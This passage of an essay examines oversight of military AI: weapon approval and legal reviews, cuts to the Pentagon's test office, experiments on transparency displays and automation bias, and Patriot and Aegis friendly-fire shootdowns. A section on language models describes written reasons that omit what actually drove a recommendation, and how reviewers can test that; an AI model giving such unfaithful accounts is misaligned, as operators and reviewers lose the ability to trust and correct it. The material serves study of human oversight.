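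Designers have an incentive to make a munition count as semi-autonomous, because it then needs neither of the two senior reviews. They can do this by adding a screen on which an operator approves each attack and removing the mode in which the munition attacks by itself. The exemption is reasonable if the operator really judges each target, but no senior official has to check whether that happens.

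The review before fielding is the most demanding. Officials must verify that the interface, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgement, which requires trials with real users. A successful trial shows only that the conditions for oversight are in place. Once the munition is in service, the military must monitor for changes that could make it fail, but no clause requires anyone to measure whether supervisors catch its errors.

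Britain's risk rating has a different weakness. Teams rate the *residual* risk, meaning what remains if the safeguards work as intended. If a targeting tool's main safeguard is an officer who reviews its recommendations, the team has to assume that the officer catches the errors. This assumption lowers the rating, which can send the tool to a less senior approver. The tools that depend most on human review could therefore get less scrutiny.

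Neither policy requires anyone to publish the decisions made at these gates, though the British one calls for as much transparency as security allows. The British Ministry of Defence has published the policy itself, with references to other internal rules replaced by "extant internal policy". It has also released *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), which record a briefing from the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency on how they were applying the policy. The ministry later published a progress report, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). According to the UK Defence Journal's account of that report, every major organisation in the ministry had appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Outsiders still cannot learn what those officers approved.

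### Legal reviews and the problem of updates

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review.

Lawyers reviewing the imagined munition need to know not only such things as its accuracy and blast size, as they would for an ordinary bomb, but also how its software tells a launcher from other vehicles. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that a review is impossible without examining design choices such as the training data and the interface, and that lawyers should join the project before engineers settle legal questions through technical choices. If most of the training images came from deserts, the munition might be lawful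 in a desert but unlawful in a forest where it confuses launchers with timber lorries. The lawyers could then approve it only for deserts, and a checker could later compare that restriction with where the force used it.

The article does not require a state to publish a review, or even to disclose that it has conducted one, so it is hard for outsiders to establish how many states conduct reviews.

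A legal review covers the weapon as it was when the lawyers examined it, but its software can change afterward. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review if the algorithms, targets or operating environment "substantially differ" from what officials approved, but it does not define "substantially". It also requires tests to confirm that developers can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct faults. The Pentagon therefore wants weapons that can be changed quickly, even though it relies on reviews that take time.

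With conventional software, engineers can usually trace a requirement to particular lines of code and retest the parts that changed. The Ministry of Defence acknowledges that they often can't do this with machine learning. Retraining the munition's software on forest images might alter how it classifies vehicles in the desert. JSP 936 therefore requires teams to test old behaviour as well as new after an update.

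If the developer updates the software every two weeks, and the force tests each version with the about 300 trials needed for a 1% error limit, it must run nearly 7,800 trials a year.

Small changes also accumulate. Suppose each update changes the software's answer on 2% of a fixed set of test images, and the changes fall independently. No single update looks substantial, but after ten updates the answer has changed at least once on 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of the images. It would be safer to compare each new version with the one the lawyers reviewed than with the previous one.

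### The Pentagon's test office

Much of this testing depends on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Under Directive 3000.09, the director oversees test standards for autonomous weapons, approves the test plans of major programmes and decides what retesting to require after some updates. Congress created the office in 1983, after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. It required the office to report directly to the secretary of defense and Congress.

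In late May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing office. He called some of its work redundant and nonessential and said the office slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. Former defense officials warned that the Pentagon would lose critical independent oversight.

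Sources differ on the size of the cut. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, has a table of authorised civilian posts that add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. In a letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026), two Democratic critics of the cuts, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, cite the same audit for a fall from 126 posts to 30, but do not mention the later rise to 45. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts the loss at nearly 100 posts, which is consistent with a starting figure of 126.

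The director's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons, according to GAO. Each post still had more programmes to cover, with nearly four in January 2026 compared with two or three before the cuts, depending on which figure for the original number of posts is right. The order also ended contractor support, and the letter cites GAO's finding that staff lost access to a central store of test data for about two months. GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

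The office gives the least attention to weapons on the Pentagon's faster acquisition route. In February 2026, it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). If the imagined munition took that route, the directive would still require tests, but the service that wanted the weapon would probably run them without the director's oversight. GAO audited weapons in general, so the effect on autonomous ones is unknown.

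Congress responded in the 2026 defense act by requiring the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. Warren and Norcross say the Pentagon has not complied. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations on test policy. The Pentagon accepted seven in full and five in part, and rejected one. According to the letter, it had acted on none by August 2026.

### Can a force check itself?

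There are good reasons to let armed forces do much of the checking. Realistic trials involve secret information about enemy jamming and decoys, and few people outside the military know enough to judge the results. Forces also want weapons that work, because a munition that attacks the wrong vehicle is wasted and may kill their own soldiers.

That interest didn't stop the services from buying the faulty rifles that led Congress to create the test office, even though their own soldiers had to carry them. A military can also want a reliable weapon without wanting its operator to think. An operator who approves everything from an accurate system makes the force faster and rarely causes a visible failure. Militaries that check themselves are therefore likely to be better at finding broken machines than at finding approvals given without thought.

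Commanders under threat also want weapons quickly. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force rejecting "a slow-moving bureaucracy". In November Hegseth issued a corrected version of recent counter-drone guidance, which aims to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approval processes for anti-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The urgency is real, since drones kill people while approvals are pending. But a supervised gun that defends a base against drones is already exempt from the senior review, so quicker approval could weaken the ordinary testing that remains.

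The officials who check military AI also depend on the people whose work they check. In the United States, the officials who approve autonomous weapons answer to the defense secretary, who wants those weapons fielded and could shrink even the legally independent test office by memorandum. GAO has raised the question of whether the test office's director has enough authority over staffing. In Britain, the boards of the Ministry of Defence's main organisations must send a yearly statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the second permanent under secretary, who works in the same ministry.

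Outside readers could correct for some of this if they had test reports to read. The American test office used to publish unclassified annual reports on the weapons it oversaw. According to Warren and Norcross, it had removed all of them from its website by 31 July 2026. Terrill (2026) reported their demand for an explanation in August, in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*.

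## Does a more transparent system give its operator real understanding?

The American directive calls for interfaces that trained operators readily understand, and the British policy expects relevant people to understand a system's outputs. The obvious way to comply is to display more information, such as a confidence score, a highlighted image or a list of reasons. An inspector can easily confirm that these features exist, but it takes experiments to find out whether they help an operator recognise a wrong recommendation. Psychologists and computer scientists have run many such experiments over the past decade, though few with soldiers.

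### One recommendation, three people

Suppose targeting software recommends a strike on a lorry parked beside a farmhouse. It labels the lorry a rocket launcher, with a score of 87%. A red patch on the image highlights a long tube on the back of the lorry. The operator can open two pieces of source intelligence: an intercepted phone call and a report of a rocket launch nearby the night before. According to the manual, the software sometimes confuses launchers with lorries carrying irrigation pipes.

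The operator has perhaps a minute or two to find out whether a lorry is a launcher. Months earlier, an engineer or legal reviewer wanted to know how the software behaves across thousands of images. If the strike goes wrong, an investigator will want to know why the software picked that lorry and what the operator saw.

Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for UNIDIR, uses "transparency" for a display that gives a real-time understanding of a system's actions, and "explainability" for an account of what the system did, given after the fact. During an operation transparency is arguably worth more, Puscas writes, while explanations can improve later reviews if there is time for them. The same information therefore has a different use for each person:

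| | Operator, during use | Engineer or reviewer, before use | Investigator, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | Shows which recommendations need a harder look | Can be compared with how often such recommendations are right | Shows how certain the lorry looked on the screen |
| Highlighted regions | Show where to look in the image | Show whether the software relies on vehicles or on their surroundings | Suggest what caused the error |
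| Source intelligence | Gives other evidence about the lorry | Shows whether the display omits contrary reports | Shows what the operator could have known |
| Known failure conditions | Help if the operator can tell that one applies | Come from testing, and show where to test further | Show whether the force knew of the fault and gave a warning |

The investigator's column depends on the force having stored all this, which is a matter of record-keeping.

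The score is easy to misread. Puscas also uses 87% as an example, asking whether it is enough to engage a target and what the remaining 13% means. The score is meaningful only if the software is *calibrated*, so that about 87 of every 100 recommendations with that score are right. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated until engineers correct their scores.

Calibration can also fail when a military uses the software in a new area. Suppose engineers calibrated it in an area where the objects scoring 87% included 87 launchers for every 13 pipe lorries. In a farming district with ten times as many pipe lorries per launcher, the objects with that score would include 87 launchers for every 130 pipe lorries, so only 40% of the recommendations displayed at 87% would be right.

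### How the explanations are made

A deep neural network calculates its score from millions of internal numbers that an operator could not interpret. Simpler models, such as linear ones, are easier to explain but far less powerful, according to Puscas. Most explanation methods therefore leave the network unchanged and are used to examine how its output varies with its input.

*Occlusion* covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. If covering the tube drops the score from 87% to 30%, that patch turns red. Gradient-based saliency methods produce a similar picture by calculating how much a slight change to each pixel would change the score.

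*LIME* (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) makes many copies of the image with different parts hidden and runs them through the network. It then fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the network's scores for images close to the original, and the weights serve as the explanation. Puscas warns that LIME has sometimes proved unreliable. One reason is that a different random set of copies can produce different weights.

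*SHAP* uses a formula from game theory to divide the score among the features of the image. Suppose the network gives 10% with both the tube and the cab hidden, 50% with only the tube visible, 30% with only the cab visible and 87% with both. Revealing the tube adds 40 points if it comes first and 57 if it comes second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 48.5. Revealing the cab adds 20 or 37 points, for an average of 28.5. The two averages add up to the full rise of 77 points.

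These methods all show which parts of the input moved the score, but not whether the score is right. If the tube is really an irrigation pipe, the red patch covers the pipe, where an operator would expect to see it on a launcher. A highlight is a useful warning when it falls somewhere absurd, such as on the farmhouse roof. It gives no warning when the machine's mistake looks sensible, which is the kind of mistake an operator is also likely to make.

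The explanations are also *local*. They cover one output, whereas an engineer usually wants a *global* account of how the system behaves. *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, a systematic review, distinguishes *post-hoc* methods, which rely on a mechanism added to the system, from intrinsic ones. The added mechanism can misrepresent the system. LIME's weighted sum, for example, only imitates the network and can be wrong about it. And no method can highlight information that the network never received, such as a report that the farmer bought pipes last week.

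### Students, drones and beer reviews

Early results for operators were encouraging. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, had participants direct several unmanned vehicles with help from a software agent that offered a preferred plan and a second choice. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and the agent's advice was wrong in three of every eight because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Performance and trust rose with transparency. Workload and response time did not, although previous research had found that transparency took operators more time and effort.

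But overall performance combines two skills, accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, and the second matters for oversight. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020), a study of crowdworkers, found that in most of the earlier experiments it reviewed, the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one, on spotting fake reviews, people scored 51% alone and 75% with help from the AI, which scored 87% by itself. In a set-up like that, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their score, even if they understand nothing about the system.

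Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Each condition had around 100 people. For the reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time, and participants could not earn a large bonus just by copying it. Some participants saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, which for the reviews meant highlighted words, mostly chosen by LIME.

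On the beer reviews, people working alone were 82% accurate, those shown the confidence score were 89% accurate, and those also shown highlights were 88% accurate. Explanations had no significant benefit on the other tasks either. These averages combined two opposite effects. An explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and law questions when it was wrong. It did not have this harmful effect on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there unaided. Explanations written by a human expert did no better. Among participants who mentioned using the highlights on reviews, about three in ten said they used them to read faster, and only 17% said they used them to check the AI.

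Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers reading beer reviews are very different from staff in a targeting cell, but later experiments with a military-style task found something similar. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave 131 students 200 missions each, with 25 seconds to choose the better of two unmanned vehicles. Advice from an aid called the Recommender was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, students also saw how it had scored each vehicle and which factors, such as rain, it had used. If the Recommender had left out rain, the rain symbol was missing from its graph, so a careful student could see the mistake.

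With the fuller display, students accepted 91% of the correct recommendations, up from about 86%, and rejected 73% of the wrong ones, up from 72%. Over 100 missions, that is about four more correct decisions, almost all from accepting correct recommendations. Students still accepted about seven of the 25 wrong recommendations in those missions.

By a standard statistical measure, the students became better at telling good advice from bad, but they also became more inclined to agree with the aid. The two effects roughly cancelled out when the advice was wrong. The fuller display also sped up correct decisions by about a second and raised the students' trust in the aid. A supplier could truthfully report that transparency improved accuracy, speed and trust, even though the operators were hardly any better at stopping mistakes.

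Tatasciore and colleagues also told about half the students whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Highly confident advice was right 90% of the time, and somewhat confident advice 60%. Students rejected 74% of the wrong recommendations with the lower label but only 64% of those with the higher one. It was reasonable for them to trust highly confident advice more, but doing so made them less likely to catch its mistakes. Overall, students with the labels did no better than students without them.

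The Recommender was wrong far more often than a military would want from targeting software. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, an earlier experiment from the same research group, more transparency helped students reject wrong advice from a less reliable aid. It did not help with a more reliable one, possibly because students had stopped examining the display closely. If soldiers behave the same way, transparency will help them least with a system that is usually right.

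One possible remedy is to show the information without the recommendation, so that operators must work out the answer themselves. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this with 142 students in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. Without a recommendation, students were slightly better at noticing when the displayed information was wrong (94% versus 93%), but they chose the right vehicle less often (85% versus 89%). The extra information improved their choices only when a recommendation came with it.

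In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues also found no gain in accuracy over a fixed display when operators could choose how much information to see. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) suggests that people who control their attention well benefit more from the added information. A display that helped one group of test users may therefore help its eventual operators less.

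The wider literature is mixed. In a meta-analysis of ten studies, Rajabiyazdi could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. Tatasciore and colleagues cite narrative reviews that are more favourable, and their own experiment found an improvement in overall accuracy. But someone checking oversight would want separate results for cases where the system's recommendation was wrong, which a single accuracy figure doesn't provide.

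### Soldiers and a replica targeting system

The largest experimental study with military participants, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), seems at first to suggest the opposite. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross rebuilt the interface of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from software, especially when many civilians might die. More detailed information eliminated this difference. The researchers found no sign that participants deferred to the machine, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

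The added detail seems to have been source intelligence rather than an explanation of how the software works. A reader commenting on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post that reproduces the abstract, describes it as three points of source data for each strike. According to the abstract, such features made participants evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

That is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically trust a machine more than a colleague. It is weaker evidence that they understood the recommendations, because someone can be willing to approve a strike without being able to recognise a wrong target. When the gap closed, participants were treating the software's intelligence like a human officer's. That is an improvement if the software deserves as much trust as the officer. If it doesn't, the extra detail has made participants less suspicious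 than they should be. Equal approval rates could also mean that participants examined both sources carefully or examined neither.

Soldiers may also ignore the machine altogether, in which case an explanation on the screen is no use to them. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices* describes realistic simulations in which participants had to decide whether to use lethal force. The findings suggest that people may sometimes disregard such a tool's data entirely, although most researchers in the field assume they will give it at least some consideration.

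Another of Schneier's readers pointed out that an operator who can see the source intelligence still cannot tell whether the system has left some out. In the farmhouse example, the phone call and the launch report both support the strike. If the software had also retrieved an invoice for irrigation pipes but ranked it too low to display, the operator would see a consistent case for attacking. A reviewer would need to compare what the system retrieved with what it showed.

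### When a language model writes the reasons

A language model can give its reasons in ordinary sentences. For example, it might write that a lorry is probably a launcher because of its shape, an intercepted call and rocket fire the previous night. An officer would find this much easier to use than a list of weights.

But the model generates the reasons word by word, as it does the recommendation, and nothing in that process guarantees that the reasons include everything that influenced the result. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer. Some models write out their reasoning before answering, and the answer then depends partly on that text. It can still depend on something in the input that the text leaves out, such as a note from a senior officer who already suspects the farm.

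A reviewer can test faithfulness by changing the input. If the model cites the intercepted call, the reviewer can remove the call and rerun the request several times, because the output may vary. If the recommendation stays the same, the call was not necessary, perhaps because the remaining evidence was enough. The reviewer can also add the senior officer's note. If the model then recommends strikes more often but its written reasons never mention the note, those reasons are unfaithful. This matters because the operator would take the recommendation as independent support for the officer's suspicion. A good result would apply only to the tested model and kind of input, so the force would have to repeat the tests after an update.

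*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for Brazil's armed forces, would have several specialised software agents work on an officer's request. The system would have to give a justification that people can trace to the data sources consulted, and a human would have to approve any recommendation that could affect weapons. Requiring traceable sources is sensible because the officer can check whether a cited report supports the claim. But it doesn't ensure that the justification is faithful, since a model can consult and cite a report that had no effect on its answer.

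Even explanations that sound accurate can make people less discerning about when to rely on a model. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who saw only a model's prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding explanations increased reliance, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The comparison between right and wrong predictions was exploratory and needs replication, but it matches what Bansal and colleagues found when they used highlights and short arguments as explanations.

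Giving people the evidence along with the explanation may help. In a fact-checking experiment with 208 crowdworkers, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who reported relying heavily on the AI tended to use its explanations, while those who relied on it less tended to use the underlying evidence. This is only an association, so evidence may make people more independent, or independent people may look for evidence. A force could find out which by randomly giving some operators access to source reports and comparing how many wrong recommendations each group caught.

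### Knowing when it fails, or how it works

Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that people can intervene effectively only if they understand how a system makes decisions. This could be called *internal* understanding. A common reply is that operators need only *functional* understanding, which means knowing what the system will do and when it will fail. Drivers brake safely without knowing how the brakes work, and Horowitz and Scharre's fighter pilot controls a missile without knowing the details of its guidance software.

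For operators, the reply is largely right. The experiments above showed people the machine's reasoning as they made each decision, which did little to help them reject bad advice. Advance knowledge of the machine's scope looks more promising. Before a simulated ship-navigation task, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025, *Transparent systems, opaque results*) told participants which features of the situation an imperfect collision-avoidance aid considered. Participants followed its advice more and performed better. At least part of the gain again came from greater compliance, so the result does not show that people caught more errors. But this kind of information takes none of the operator's time during an attack. For example, an operator who knows that the targeting software analyses only images knows that the phone call is separate evidence.

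Functional understanding has gaps, however. Operators can be warned only about known failures, and an enemy has every reason to look for new ones. A warning is also useless if the operator can't tell when it applies. Operators can notice fog, for example, but they can't tell from the screen that the training data contained no lorries of a certain make. And an operator warned that the software confuses launchers with pipe lorries still can't tell from the warning which of the two is parked beside the farmhouse.

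Understanding a system's internals helps with undiscovered failures, but mainly when engineers have that understanding. Suppose an engineer runs an explanation method over 500 images and finds the red patches mostly on sand, because launchers in the training data usually stood in deserts. The engineer can predict that the software will miss launchers in forests and mistake other desert vehicles for launchers, before either error occurs in battle. If further tests confirm the prediction, the manual can list it as a failure condition. The functional knowledge that operators need therefore comes partly from engineers who have looked inside the system, so the reply is a poor argument for abandoning explainability altogether, as some states at the Geneva talks would like.

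The last gap is about the particular lorry. To close it, the operator needs another image or a report from someone who has seen the lorry, and enough time to examine this evidence. Neither kind of understanding of the software can replace evidence about the target.

The functional standard is easier to verify because a reviewer can check an operator's answers against what the software does. The reviewer can show the operator new cases, ask whether the software will get each one right, and then run the software. The software should succeed on half the cases and fail on the other half. If it is right 95% of the time and the cases reflect that, an operator who always answers "right" will score 95% without knowing anything about when it fails. With 40 balanced cases, someone guessing would get 26 or more correct only about 4% of the time, so a score of 26 is decent evidence that the operator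 knows something, but a force should require much more than that from someone who approves strikes.

A reviewer has no such key for internal understanding. An operator can recite that the network detects edges and combines them into shapes, yet be unable to predict any of its mistakes. The reviewer can, however, check the explanation method that highlights regions of the image. Hiding the highlighted region should lower the network's score more than hiding a random region of the same size. Replacing the network's learned numbers with random ones should change the highlights. If the highlights stay the same, the method is tracing outlines in the image and reveals nothing about what the network learned.

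To check whether operators use source intelligence, a reviewer could give them recommendations whose sources contradict the software's label, such as a "launcher" with the pipe invoice attached, and count how many operators notice. The results would also matter after an accident. Puscas warns that a fully transparent system could leave the operator with all the blame for an error, since the information was there to see. A force that blames an operator on these grounds should have to produce test results showing that its operators could use that information in the time they had.

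## Does training make operators better at catching the machine's errors?

An operator usually learns from a course, not from the screen, that targeting software confuses rocket launchers with lorries carrying pipes. This is one reason the Geneva drafts and the American and British rules all call for training. Past shootdowns and a few experiments suggest that training changes how readily people follow a faulty machine, sometimes for the worse, because armies have also trained crews to trust a machine too much.

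### How automation bias arises

Automation bias leads to errors of *commission*, such as bombing a pipe lorry because the software recommended it, and errors of *omission*, such as overlooking a real launcher because the software raised no alarm.

Even a conscientious operator can make these mistakes. Suppose someone reviews 200 recommendations in a shift and two of them are wrong. If a proper check takes two minutes, checking everything takes almost seven hours and finds two mistakes. An operator who also has to answer the radio and brief a commander will start to skim, and for the 198 correct recommendations skimming gives the same result as checking. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and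 simple practice does not eliminate it.

Long periods without a failure are also a problem, because they make operators complacent. Hawley (2017) observes this in *Patriot Wars*, drawing on more than 35 years as a psychologist working with the US Army's Patriot air defence missiles. Hawley also observes that people who only monitor a machine are slow to notice when something goes wrong and slow to take over. An Army general described the operators' job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

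### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a Cold War system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no friendly aircraft to hit. Patriot works much lower, in crowded airspace, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode.

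The Army changed its view of automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage every step. Hawley warned about this reliance on automation in a 1992 paper, but the Army did not act on the warning and went on to reduce its crews' experience and training. By 2002 its official guidance made automatic mode the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

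Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no reply. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen.

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, lists eight contributory factors. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, that its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of IFF. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the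 battery was working alone, not that the weapon chose its own targets. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world and was much broader than one based on Iraq's own weapons would have been.

Training was another factor, although the inquiry described the crew as "fully trained". The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their course covered generic threats but did not focus on those specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The crew had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), American investigators found no negligence because the crew had followed the procedures and rules of engagement. An inspector visiting the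 battery the day before would therefore have found a trained crew ready to follow its instructions.

Accounts differ on how much the crew decided. Hawley writes in a 2007 Army report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, that the crew had less than ten seconds. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a human in the loop confirmed a wrongly identified target. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, which suggests that the Tornado was one of these cases.

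Commanders responded by having batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that a system in automatic mode could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at the false track. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The new safeguard depended on the director remembering, under pressure, which mode the batteries were in.

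An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, who had not aborted the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this unfair, since both crews did what the Army had trained them to do. The board also criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement, and called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Operational tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft and missiles, but the Army never told its crews this in training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing as saying that, after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles, some of the skills officers needed to keep track of everything in the air had "atrophied".

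The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that a largely automatic system with operators trained to trust it would suit a heavy missile attack. The Iraq war instead involved nine enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. American Patriot units mistakenly shot down two of those aircraft, or about one per 20,000 flights, but they fired at only 11 targets, so 18% of their engagements were against their own side. A crew that knew only how rarely the software misidentified aircraft would have badly overestimated how far to trust an alarm.

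With better training, the first crew might have waited, though nobody can show this. A working IFF would have saved the Tornado regardless of the crew's training.

### The Navy taught its crews differently

The US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job on warships and can also fire with or without a person's approval. Kahn and colleagues compare how the Army and Navy used these systems. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each aircraft, who could do this by hand even when the software was in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the IFF equipment might be malfunctioning. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Navy's choices favoured human decisions, while the Army's favoured the machine's.

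People also make fatal mistakes. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian vessels, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They seem to have misread the information under extreme stress, so they probably didn't deliberately overrule the machine. The case still shows why training shouldn't simply teach operators to doubt whatever is on the screen.

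The comparison with Patriot is weaker than it looks. The manual appeared three years after the Vincennes incident, so it is not evidence of how the Navy had trained that crew. It also told sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if they were short of time and had no correct IFF response. A crew that followed this advice could have fired at the Tornado too. Kahn and colleagues give no error rates for either system, and the two services faced different threats.

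A more recent case suggests that it also matters how crews train together. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group and narrowly missed another. According to the U.S. Navy, the causes included too few opportunities for the cruiser to train with the rest of the group and a lack of "forceful backup", its term for crew members speaking up against a mistake. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) also describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators still held the commanding officer responsible, finding the decision to fire neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" on the information available. Checking only individual certificates would not have revealed that the ships had trained together too little.

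Such accidents continue. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, and an American aircraft shot down an F-16 in December, according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026). The F-16 investigation was still under way, and neither case is evidence about training until investigators establish what the operators saw and what they had learned.

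### Experiments with bad advice

Investigators cannot rerun a shootdown with a better-trained crew, so experiments are the best way to isolate the effect of training. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied a related question, whether people who know more about AI rely on it more sensibly. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a simulated military task. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested.

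Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this excessive trust levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The pattern resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence. A one-day introduction to AI could therefore make an operator more likely to trust it too much. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in knowledge, so they did not show that teaching someone about AI changes that person's trust in this way.

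Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how far random advice can sway people. In two experiments, participants had to tell enemy combatants from civilians in unclear images and decide whether to kill. A robot, either physically present or on a screen, then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell. The robot's physical presence made no difference, and a more humanlike appearance increased trust only modestly.

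Suppose someone is right 70% of the time, the robot disagrees at random half the time, and the person gives way in two of every three disagreements. One answer in three then changes, and accuracy falls to 0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/3, or about 57%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) is the most relevant study of people in uniform. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who did the same aircraft task in May 2025, with 702 members of the public from the earlier study who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public group did so in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjustment for differences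 between the groups.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that training caused the difference. The cadets were much better at the task from the start. They scored 77% in practice, while the public scored 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to an answer. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and knowledge of it. But knowledge of AI had no significant effect of its own, so West Point's AI teaching may not be the explanation. The academy also selects its students, and future officers may take a military task more seriously.

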